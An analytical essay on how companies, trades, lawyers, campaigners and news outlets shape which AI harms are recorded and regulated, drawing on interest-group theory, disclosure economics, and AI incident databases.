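# How commercial and professional interests shape which AI harms get documented and regulated

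## How an AI harm becomes a record and then a rule

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can hurt people, as when a translation program garbles a document or a hiring tool screens out qualified applicants. The public and lawmakers learn about such harms largely from groups with something at stake, including companies that build AI, trades that compete with it, lawyers, campaigners and newspapers. These groups gain or lose money, work, status or influence depending on which harms others believe in. Each offers harm narratives, meaning accounts of what an AI system did or may do, whom it hurts, who is to blame and what should be done. Their interests affect which harms people record, how they count them and which ones lawmakers regulate.

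In March 2024 the governor of Tennessee signed the ELVIS Act, which added "voice" to a state law that already protected a person's name, image and likeness. The act was meant to stop people from using AI to clone singers' voices. The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy awards, had joined the governor to introduce the bill that January, and artists testified for it. The official announcement, the Tennessee Governor's Office's *PHOTOS* (2024), quotes the head of the record companies' trade association and lists 20 other organizations that supported the act. It credits the state's music industry with more than 61,617 jobs and $5.8 billion of output. It does not give a count of cloned voices or name any musician whose voice had been cloned.

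In the other case, a US court had refused asylum to a Pashto-speaking refugee because her written statement seemed to place other people at an event she had described going through alone. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a crisis translator who specializes in Afghan languages, reviewed the papers and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we", according to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, lists the case as *Incident 532*, with an "unknown" developer and a single news report, published three years after the incident. Refused asylum seekers have no trade association, and the nearest thing to a sponsor here was Mirkhail's organization, Respond Crisis Translation, whose translators have their own stake in the issue.

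### Where a harm can drop out

The idea that injuries drop out in stages comes from the sociology of law. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divided the steps leading to a dispute into naming (recognizing an experience as injurious), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that person for a remedy). They argued that most injuries drop out early, before any court could hear about them. For example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when they stopped accepting this as normal.

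An AI harm goes through several steps before a statute covers it. After the harm happens, people notice it, record it, and count it with similar harms. They then attribute it to a cause and propose a remedy, a legislature takes up the issue, and drafters write the rule.

New York City's law on hiring software shows clearly how harms can go unnoticed and unrecorded. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who use such tools to obtain a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and tell candidates. State auditors then checked how well the city enforced it. Applicants often do not know that AI screened them, according to a state comptroller's newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, so they have no reason to complain. Those who do complain may not get through, since 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 line never reached the responsible department,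 according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department received very few complaints in two years, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. It answered the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to study why complaints were so rare. But a nearly empty complaints file is what one would expect if employers were obeying the law, and also what one would expect if three calls in four went astray. (All three accounts of the audit come from firms that sell legal advice or bias audits, and worried employers are good for their business. The findings themselves are the comptroller's.)

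Counting harms takes money and someone who wants the answer. *Symposium*, an article on reproductive biomedicine, uses the term "undone science" for research that campaigners want and no one adequately funds. The 40 percent figure that circulates for machine translation in asylum cases has weak support. A translator at Respond Crisis Translation told Rest of World that he would expect at least 40 percent of asylum decisions to be wrong if people relied on machines. Later that year, in The Star's *AI’s ‘insane’ translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023), the group's founder cited a translator's estimate that machine translation had caused problems in 40 percent of the Afghan cases he had worked on. These are a forecast and a recollection, possibly from the same man, rather than counts of cases. Official counts also have gaps. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the New York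 bias audits measure unequal outcomes only by race and gender. A tool that screened out older applicants could therefore pass.

Then someone has to assign a cause. The entry for Incident 532 names US Citizenship and Immigration Services as the alleged user of the translation tool. The article behind the entry reports that a judge refused the claim, but it doesn't identify who ran the translation. It could have been the agency, a lawyer or a helper with a phone, and a ban on government use would not cover the helper. Such gaps are common, and Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of the database's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer.

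Political scientists call the next step agenda-setting, in which lawmakers come to treat some problems, and not others, as needing a decision. Incident records can contribute to this, as Ledford (2025) describes in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, but people or organisations still have to do the lobbying. In Nashville, the music bodies presented witnesses and a jobs figure, and pointed to a one-word gap in an existing statute.

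Lawmakers can still drop a harm from a rule while drafting it. Earlier versions of a Connecticut bill on hiring tools would have made employers disclose the core reasons for a decision against someone; Cunningham and Witt report that the current text no longer includes this requirement. In Illinois, a ban on discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect in January 2026, but by June the state had postponed the detailed rules on how employers must notify workers. Both gaps return the harm to the first stage, where someone has to recognize it, because a worker who learns neither that a tool was involved nor why it counted against her is unlikely to notice discrimination. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or cite the naming-blaming-claiming scheme, describes phases that repeat, which linear accounts of the stages miss.

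### The arithmetic of selection

A simple formula covers the early losses:

**records = cases × chance that someone notices × chance that someone then records**

A harm with fewer cases can produce more records, even when no one lies. In an invented example, one harm has 100 cases and another has 10,000. People notice 62.5 percent of the first harm's cases and record 80 percent of those, which yields 50 records. They notice only 2 percent of the second harm's cases and record 5 percent of those, which yields 10. Ranking the harms by records would put the first ahead by five to one, although the second has a hundred times as many cases. A sponsor who pays for a hotline, a survey or a press officer raises the chances that people notice and record a case, without changing the number of cases.

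People go wrong when they use the formula in reverse, to estimate cases from records. Ten records mean 10,000 cases if the combined chance is 0.001, but 20 cases if it is 0.5. Trends can mislead in the same way. If the chance of noticing the larger harm rises from 2 to 3 percent, records rise by half even though the number of cases hasn't changed. Reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told Booth that growing media scrutiny accounts for part of the rise. He also described the two filters, saying that journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of the coverage.

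One of these chances can occasionally be measured. In the New York test calls, auditors compared the number of complaints they made with the number that came through. They also rechecked 32 companies' published bias audits, in which the city had found one problem, and flagged at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 are real, the city's reviewers caught about 6 percent of them. No such test exists for harms that no one perceives, and Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) observed in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* that many of these "simply have no hope of being recorded".

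The formula leaves out severity, false reports and double counting. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an anonymous translator described a machine translation that had changed "I" to "we" and ruined an asylum case, but the document was in Dari rather than Pashto. This may be a second case or the first one with a detail changed.

### Who gains from which harms

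The table lists what each kind of interested party stands to gain. These incentives are not evidence that a given company or group acted on them. Incumbents are established industries or professions whose income AI may reduce.

| Interested party | Harms it gains from stressing | Harms it gains from playing down |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Dangers that imply a powerful product, or that justify rules rivals would find costly | Injuries that bring lawsuits, lost customers or limits on their own products |
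| Incumbent industries | Copying of their work; faults in cheaper AI substitutes | The same faults in their own products |
| Professions and unions | Mistakes that follow when a machine replaces a member | Human error rates; poor service where members are scarce or expensive |
| Security vendors | Threats their products claim to stop | Threats no product of theirs can stop |
| Advocacy groups and their funders | The harm they exist to fight | Harms that compete for the same donations and attention |
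| Plaintiffs' lawyers | Injuries with a clear victim and a defendant who can pay | Thinly spread harms; the client's own part in the injury |
| News publishers | Stories that draw subscribers; AI firms' use of their articles | Errors from AI in their own newsrooms |

AI companies have the most complicated position. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the filing for its initial public offering. Its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Length alone proves little, since the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400. But Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies have an ordinary legal reason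 to disclose such risks, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk they read about beforehand.

Readers of the same filing also accused Anthropic of saying too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the company had played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it told people other than investors little about the risks they face.

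Outside the prospectus, warnings about AI's dangers can work as advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking enormous sums need to be selling an enormously powerful technology, and that buyers can presume a machine able to end civilization can also do routine office work. Warnings can also support rules that burden rivals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big US laboratories issued their warnings as cheaper Chinese open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) were narrowing their lead. Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor, has warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI favor could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. His warning goes against his financial interest in Anthropic, but he also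 co-founded Palantir, another technology company with a stake in how governments regulate AI.

People who dismiss the extinction warnings also have financial interests. In TechRadar's *Stop worrying about an AI apocalypse*, an engineer at Surfshark, which sells privacy software, called the warnings a "marketing move". Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, made much the same charge on the website of Pull the Plug, a campaign that solicits donations and stresses everyday harms such as copyright theft. The news site Zeteo ran one essay on each side. In a note to the skeptical one, Marx (2026), *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the editor asks readers to buy a subscription.

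### Three faults, and what motive can settle

Critics of interested parties tend to conflate three complaints. The simplest is that a claim is false. If the refugee's original Pashto had used "we", the claim of a translation error would have been false, and anyone who knew the language could have shown this by comparing the two texts.

A true claim can also mislead if someone picked it out of many. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this, drawing on the history of the tobacco industry. In the model, scientists choose between a familiar action that works half the time and a new one that in fact works slightly more often. They run trials, share results and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Policy makers, who run no trials, begin skeptical of the new action. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who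 passes on only the genuine results that make the new action look worse.

There are always some misleading results to pass on. If the new action succeeds 55 percent of the time and each scientist tries it ten times, about one batch in four will show fewer than five successes. Under many of the model's settings, the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite, although no one had faked anything. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to fool. Real policy makers need not take every result at face value, as the simulated ones do, so we can't use the model to estimate how often selective sharing works. It does show why policy makers have to ask for the findings that were left out, as well as check the accuracy of those they receive.

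Interests can also shape the remedies people propose. The translator on PBS mentioned lost jobs and endangered asylum cases in the same sentence, and on the same program the policy director of Respond Crisis Translation called for paid work for Afghan translators. One can accept everything they reported about the pronoun and still prefer another fix, such as having a person check each machine draft. That fix has interested supporters too. An officer of Tarjimly, a nonprofit that supplies volunteer translators, told Rest of World that machine output needs human review, which would suit Tarjimly. AI companies also face suspicion over the remedies they propose. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big firms' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse but proposes its own structure for safety talks, so it objects to the remedy the firms want. Anthropic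 was on the defensive over its own leaked AI bill that same month, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*.

None of these faults follows from motive alone. Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true. If a witness would assert it nine times in ten when it is true and one time in ten when it is false, her assertion raises that chance to 69 percent. If another witness has so much at stake that she would assert it nine times in ten either way, the chance stays at 20 percent. Her motive makes her assertion useless as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true. Her assertion would lower the chance only if she were more likely to make it when the claim was false.

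Some people profit from warning that AI could cause human extinction, and others profit from denying it. The warning and the denial can't both be false, so profiting from a claim doesn't refute it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over the danger, wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt"; Serazio replied that a risk can be real and still help sell the product. Jones also objected that Coxon had given little detail about how the catastrophe would happen. Unlike the objection about marketing, this one bears on whether Coxon is right.

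Discounting everyone with a stake would also lose much of the best information. The shipyard workers who wanted compensation were right that their lungs had been harmed. The tobacco companies' own research had already linked smoking to disease when they set out to create doubt about that link.

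## What theories of interest groups predict

People with a large stake in an AI harm are not always heard. The refugee whose statement a machine garbled had more to lose than most singers do from a cloned voice, but the singers had a trade body standing beside the governor. Economists, sociologists and legal scholars developed theories to explain such differences, mostly by studying fields such as railroads, coal and medicine. These theories lead to testable predictions about AI harms.

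### Who pays for the lobbying

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Olson (1965) argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily organize to pursue it, contrary to a common assumption. If a group wins a better law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. A self-interested member of a large group therefore does better to let others do the work. Since every member can reason this way, the work may never get done, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it.

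Suppose a rule on hiring software would save five vendors $2 million each and cost a million job applicants $20 each. The applicants stand to lose $20 million, twice what the vendors stand to gain. If a lobbying campaign costs $500,000, any one vendor would still profit after paying for all of it. An applicant who gave up a day's wages to fight the rule would lose more than the $20 it would cost them. Olson expected even small groups to spend less than would be best for the group as a whole, and their biggest members to pay more than their share.

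Large groups do organize when something besides the shared goal holds them together, such as a union's power to make everyone in a workplace join or a benefit that only contributors receive. Olson suggested that big pressure groups owe their membership to their other activities and lobby as a by-product. The Recording Academy fits this description because it runs the Grammys regardless of whether it is lobbying for a bill. Applicants rejected by a hiring tool have no such organization. Olson discusses groups like theirs under the heading "those who suffer in silence" in his last chapter.

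If Olson is right, an AI harm that falls heavily on a few parties should produce more records, more studies and earlier laws than one that does the same total damage spread thinly over many. To test this, researchers would need to estimate the damage without relying on complaints or news reports, for example by surveying randomly chosen people. They would also have to account for donors, because many groups that campaign about AI live on donations, and Olson wrote in a footnote that his theory is "not particularly useful" for studying philanthropic groups. A foundation can pay for a spokesman for scattered people who would never have organized themselves. The choice of which people to support then depends on the donors' concerns, which Olson's theory doesn't explain.

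### Rules that an industry wants

Olson explained who can lobby, and George Stigler, another economist, asked what they lobby for. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly that industry. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, barriers against new rivals, fixed prices, and measures that weaken substitutes for its product or help products that go with it. Butter producers, for example, wanted the state to hold back margarine. Stigler reasoned that industries usually prefer barriers to cash because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would take a share of it.

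Stigler tested the idea on state limits on truck weight. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so he expected stricter limits in states where rail journeys were short. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where good roads could bear the load. Data from the early 1930s showed all three patterns, which together accounted for about half of the variation between states in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In a second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, over half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust".

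Stigler is known for a stronger claim than these tests support. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify it with that idea. Even an appreciative essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, says that he "overclaims" in his most famous line. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is that a rule can make people safer and still favor large firms. For example, requiring companies to prove new drugs safe and effective favors big companies, which can handle the expense far better than small ones.

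AI rules could also burden small companies more than large ones. A $5 million safety test would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with $5 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $10 million. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on Stigler and Olson to warn that big technology companies will shape the AI rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to the general law on contracts, injuries and fraud.

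However, Stigler's list also includes butter producers, and any trade that AI competes with is in their position. His theory would fit a law that burdens small AI developers, but also one that burdens all AI developers to protect, say, translators. It can be tested only if someone states beforehand which industry is politically strongest in a given place. Researchers could then repeat the truck study, comparing how strictly each state limits an AI product with the strength of the threatened trade there and with an independent measure of harm. If strictness varied with the harm and not with the trade's strength, his theory would be wrong about AI.

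Interest groups can rarely justify a regulation to the public by self-interest alone. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, written in 1983 while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, started from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition. His 1999 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* argued that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it, because the moral group supplies the public justification and the commercial group helps pay for the political effort.

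The two groups want slightly different laws. Bootleggers gain from a ban on Sunday sales but would lose from an effective ban on Sunday drinking, so their influence should show in the details of the law. Yandle's best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, costly devices that remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups were pleased, and so were producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern states. A simple limit on emissions would have let plants switch to cleaner western coal. Yandle's other clues include stricter standards for newcomers than for existing firms, and clauses that exempt firms already in business.

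Yandle's theory implies that lasting AI laws will have both moral and commercial backers, and that their texts will contain details that help only the commercial backers. A law might require a licensed person to check every output, even though a maximum error rate would have addressed the moral concern. The theory is too easy to confirm. Yandle wrote that once he has explained it, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be "everywhere", and in the same article he cast the European Union as a bootlegger for resisting a cheaper way to cut carbon emissions. A fair test would sort each bill's supporters into the two groups before checking whether it passed and lasted, and would include bills that failed. If bills with only moral support passed and lasted as often as bills with both kinds, commercial support would be unnecessary.

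### Professions and the work they claim

The sociologist Andrew Abbott thought that professions fight mainly over work, though they care about income too. *The System of Professions* (1988) describes them as rivals for jurisdiction, the recognized right to handle a certain kind of problem. A profession claims a problem by diagnosing it, reasoning about it and treating it, and presses the claim in workplaces, before the public and in law. One profession's gain is usually another's loss, and a new technology can reopen a boundary that looked settled. Some contests end with one occupation working under another's supervision, as nurses did under physicians, or with the two dividing the tasks or the clients.

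Companies that sell AI systems, and less qualified workers who use them, can take over a profession's work much as a rival profession would. Abbott's account suggests that a profession will object most to AI in the work that defines it. It will tend to describe AI's errors as failures of judgment that only a trained member could catch, and ask that members supervise the AI. It will probably object less to AI in tasks it has already passed down to assistants, even where errors are as frequent.

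Researchers could use that last point to test the idea by comparing what a professional body says about two AI tools with similar error rates, one that does the profession's central work and one that does its paperwork. If the body's objections followed the error rates or the severity of the errors, jurisdiction would explain little about them. Supervision could also be the right remedy, and therapists who want a therapist in charge may be protecting their patients, their work or both.

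### What silence gives away

All of these groups choose what to publish, and what they leave out can be informative. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyzed a seller who can report or withhold each piece of data about a product but can't lie about it. The buyer knows the seller wants a sale. In this model, the seller ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. Milgrom credited the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

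Suppose an AI company's harm rate is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 10 percent. Everyone knows that the company has measured it, publishing costs nothing, and the company wants to look as safe as possible.

1. If companies never published, readers would assume the average, (1 + 5 + 10) / 3, or about 5.3 percent. A company at 1 percent looks much worse than it is, so it publishes.
2. Readers now know that a silent company is not at 1 percent. They put it at (5 + 10) / 2, or 7.5 percent, so a company at 5 percent publishes as well.
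3. Only companies at 10 percent still have a reason to keep quiet, and readers take silence to mean 10 percent. Keeping quiet gains them nothing.

Economists call this unraveling. In Milgrom's general proof, no seller is underrated, because a seller whose data were better than buyers believed would simply publish them. A rational buyer's judgments are correct on average, so if buyers never underrate a seller, they can't overrate one either.

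The argument fails if readers can't tell whether there is anything to withhold. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers hold back forecasts that would move their company's share price without affecting its earnings. Dye's answer, as Smith explains it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that some managers have no forecast and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can withhold it without being identified.

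In the AI example, suppose there is only an even chance that a company has measured its harm rate. Out of 600 companies, 300 haven't measured. Of the other 300, 100 have found a rate of 1 percent, 100 a rate of 5 and 100 a rate of 10. The companies at 1 and 5 publish. That leaves 400 silent companies, namely the 300 that don't know their rate, which average 5.33 percent, and the 100 at 10 percent. The average among them is:

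**(300 × 5.33 + 100 × 10) / 400 = 6.5 percent**

Readers therefore take silence to mean 6.5 percent. A company at 5 percent still gains by publishing, and a company at 10 percent looks 3.5 points safer than it is. The more certain readers are that a company has measured, the less it gains by hiding a bad result:

| Chance that a company has measured | Rate that readers infer from silence | What a company at 10 percent gains by silence |
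|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 6.5% | 3.5 points |
| 90% | 8.8% | 1.2 points |
| 100% | 10% | Nothing |

Whether a company should avoid measuring depends on whether it can keep the result secret. With an even chance of measurement, a company that measures in secret will appear to have a rate of 1, 5 or 6.5 percent, depending on what it finds, for an average of about 4.2. If it doesn't measure, it will appear to have a rate of 6.5 percent. Measuring in secret therefore lowers its apparent rate by about 2.3 points on average. The company gains by not measuring only if measuring costs more than that reduction is worth, or if it is already fairly sure that the result will be bad.

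A legal duty to publish any measurement changes this. Silence then means that a company hasn't measured, and readers assume its rate is the average, 5.3 percent. A company with no idea of its rate would also expect to measure 5.3 percent on average, so it would pay for the test and on average gain nothing. A company that suspects its rate is 10 percent would expect the test to make it look much worse than average. Readers who know that companies have such suspicions will begin to distrust the ones that don't measure, and the unraveling can start again. Lawsuits that let the other side demand internal files also discourage measurement. A law that requires companies to publish their measurements, but doesn't require them to measure, could therefore leave everyone knowing less.

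These models predict that companies will publish more about a harm once outsiders can confirm that the companies have measured it, and will measure less where they would have to hand over the results. But Smith notes that managers often release bad news, more often than the models can explain, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candor. An AI company may publish an unflattering report about its own product for similar reasons, and the report does not show how much the company withheld.

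Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The seller then reports the most favorable items, and a rational buyer assumes that every missing item is no better than the worst one reported. The simulated policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model did not assume this, so true results could mislead them.

### When opponents bring out the truth

Less skeptical readers may still learn the truth if interested parties expose each other, as Paul Milgrom and John Roberts discuss in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) state in *Competition in Persuasion* that this requires, for every possible truth, a party who wants it known. That party must also have proof.

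Machine translation of asylum papers shows how the condition can fail. Companies that sell it will publicize any evidence that machines translate Pashto better than people do, and translators will publicize any evidence that people do better. But if machines and people both make serious mistakes in Pashto, neither group gains from showing it. Refugees would gain, but have no test results and no association. By Olson's reasoning, the party missing from such a debate will often be a large group whose members each have little reason or means to organize. The other parties may still argue fiercely, so their dispute is poor evidence that the whole truth is coming out.

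Competition can reduce disclosure. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that works for one patient in five. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better for them, and the other half buy only a drug that will probably work for them. Each company decides whether to let patients find out if its drug works for them. If neither company discloses this, each sells to 25 percent of patients. If both disclose it, each sells to 34 percent. But if only one discloses it, that company sells to 20 percent and its rival to 40, because the patients who always buy choose the rival's drug when they learn that the first won't help them. Both companies therefore withhold the information, although they and the patients would be better off if both disclosed it.

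If two rival drug companies could test each other's drugs, each would reveal the other's results and patients would learn everything. This suggests that AI companies' tests of each other's models should reveal faults that their tests of their own models leave out. AI companies would still have no reason to look for faults common to all AI models. Trades that compete with AI do have a reason, so they can provide useful evidence despite their interest.

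Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no party can drown out the others with useless messages. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that US rulemaking lets parties do something very close to that. Courts can overturn a rule if the agency failed to address an important comment, so officials can't safely skip any. A wealthy company can file thousands of pages of accurate studies and legal argument. Groups without paid experts can't keep up and drop out, so the agency gets detailed comments from only one side. Wagner called this information capture, meaning influence gained through the volume and complexity of what a party submits.

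Companies may have innocent reasons for long filings, since AI is technical and they know their own systems best. If Wagner is right, fewer kinds of groups will take part as a proposed AI rule becomes more technical, and the final text will change most on points that only one side addressed. Researchers could test both predictions by comparing drafts, comments and final rules. If the agency changed the text as often on points that both sides had argued in detail, the volume of filings would seem to matter less.

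### What it takes to prove capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a standard for claims that an industry has captured its regulator in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which he edited with David Moss. Those who allege capture should first define the public interest at stake, clearly enough that others can dispute the definition. They should then show that the industry intended to shift policy and acted to do so, and that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's. This standard is stricter than that of critics who are quick to allege capture when a company benefits from a rule.

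A rule that benefits an industry does not prove that the industry captured the regulator. A rule requiring the removal of lead from drinking water is good for companies that make filters, and it is still a good rule. In a 2004 article on drug approval, *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter showed that older and larger firms can get better treatment even from a regulator that no one has captured, because of how it learns about products and responds to patients. If an AI agency approved the biggest laboratories' models fastest, it might be doing so for similar reasons.

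In one of Yandle's cases, the US government closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers in the 1990s to protect the northern spotted owl, and lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own, saw its quarterly earnings rise by 81 percent. It had also hired biologists to look for owl habitat outside its own timberland. This is evidence of a benefit and, arguably, of intent and action. But Yandle doesn't ask how much forest the owls needed, and without an answer we can't tell whether policy moved away from the public interest. Similarly, intent and action are easy to show for the ELVIS Act, because the music industry openly helped to introduce it, but it would still have to be shown that the act's protection of voices burdens the public more than it should.

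The truck limits come closer to meeting the standard. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. The public reason for the weight limits is to protect roads, but a loaded truck does the same damage however many stations it serves. Stigler called the railroads' part in such rules "incontrovertible", though he inferred it from the rules and cited no letters or meetings. For AI, the comparable evidence would be a law that treats two equally risky systems differently because only one competes with an established trade, along with records of that trade asking for the difference.

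## What incident databases and official counts record

Testing Stigler's theory on AI laws requires a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the trades and companies fighting over those laws. Public AI incident databases and official counts can fall short of this. Journalists decide which events reach the databases, and companies file nearly all of the reports behind one of the most quoted official counts, which covers child abuse material linked to AI.

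### From news stories to incidents

Sean McGregor, a software researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. He modeled it on aviation, where investigators archive every accident so the whole industry can learn from it. The database opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors assign it to an incident, so ten articles about one crash make one entry. Annotators label the entries using a scheme from a research center at Georgetown University. When Ledford downloaded the database in August 2024, it held 3,545 news reports about 721 incidents, or about five per incident.

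The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of 38 mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which opened in 2023 and is mostly automated. A commercial service called Event Registry scans world news, groups the articles into incidents and labels the type of harm. Each incident's headline and summary come from the outlet with the most web traffic, so a policymaker who skims the monitor sees that outlet's version of events. Other outlets can describe the same incident very differently. In the coverage of an Amazon hiring tool that marked down women, Ledford found that some articles attributed the bias to sexist training data, while others presented the software as a better judge than a person.

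Grouping articles keeps a press office from inflating the count, since a hundred stories about one event add only one incident. But it also hides how large an event was. One estimate, cited by Booth, is that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour in the winter of 2025–26, or about 160,000 a day. A single entry could cover all of them, just as a single entry covers the refugee's garbled statement. Neither tracker has a denominator, such as the total number of uses or people, from which to calculate a rate. If incidents double while the use of AI triples, the count rises even though AI has become safer per use.

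Reports in the AI Incident Database grew by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. By Booth's figures, the 2025 total passed the 2024 total within ten months, so the monthly pace was at least 20 percent higher. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to sort the incidents by type, though they haven't fully validated it. In its classification, reports of malicious use, mostly scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. Incidents involving people's relations with chatbots, including delusions that the chatbots reinforced, also rose in 2025, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell.

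The recorded fall in discrimination is the least trustworthy of these trends. A person who has lost money to a deepfake can describe what happened and often has a video to show, but a job applicant screened out by software may not know it. Mylius made a similar point about privacy harms and the erosion of rights, which happen gradually and give reporters no single event to cover. News outlets also favor new topics, and biased algorithms were no longer new by 2025.

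The editors' choices affect the trends too. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that after eight years the database "still constantly refines" its criteria for what to include. The same post calls the database the world's standard measure of real AI harms and ends with an appeal for donations. Atherton, one of the editors, told Booth that many entries lack a developer's name because of what reporters can find out. When a scam spreads on Facebook, for example, they name its owner, Meta, but rarely learn which tool the scammer used.

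### Two counts of harm to workers

Ledford asked whether policymakers could use AI incident trackers to learn how AI affects workers. The OECD monitor returned 600 incidents and the AI Incident Database returned 57. The two counts measure such different things that we can infer almost nothing about workers from the tenfold gap.

The 600 are incidents in the United States between January 2023 and August 2024 in which the monitor's software listed workers among those affected. "Workers" here includes both the people who build AI systems and the people those systems replace. The monitor had marked 35 percent of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25 percent of all its incidents. About 210 of the 600 were therefore warnings about harms that had not yet happened, leaving about 390 that were not. Warnings can be useful to legislators, but a total that combines them with actual events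 does not show how many there were of either.

The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched the full text of its articles for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "worker death", and found about 126 incidents. Ledford kept only those where an article showed that AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk in the workplace. Fewer than half qualified, and they make up 8 percent of the database. All six incidents that mentioned scheduling were about labor, but only 11 of the 33 that mentioned compensation were, because many of the others concerned settlements with consumers or the internal affairs of AI companies. Ledford counted a performer's likeness as part of the performer's labor but excluded deepfakes unless someone had to make or accept them as a condition of a job. Because the total depends on such judgments, another reasonable researcher might have counted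 40 incidents or 90.

In the OECD monitor, worker incidents cluster in arts and entertainment, where, according to Ledford, 70 percent of future threats list workers as affected. The Hollywood strikes, in which performers and writers demanded limits on AI, drew heavy coverage. Olson's theory would predict this, because a union can call a strike and a strike makes news. Ledford suspects that the trackers overrepresent such industries but can't confirm it, because neither tracker provides an independent estimate of the harm in each industry.

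### A million and a half reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a nonprofit that the US Congress set up to receive tips about child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies that become aware of suspected abuse material on their services to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, so its count of reports does not depend on the press. In 2023 NCMEC began to track reports linked to generative AI. It received 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) puts the 2025 total at more than 1.5 million.

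The public first heard about the surge in July 2025 from a New York Times article, which The Star also ran as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025). According to the article, there were 485,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in half a year, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI. Less than two weeks later, two US senators introduced a bill on abuse material in AI training data. Senator Cornyn's announcement, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), cited "nearly half a million incidents" as evidence that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate".

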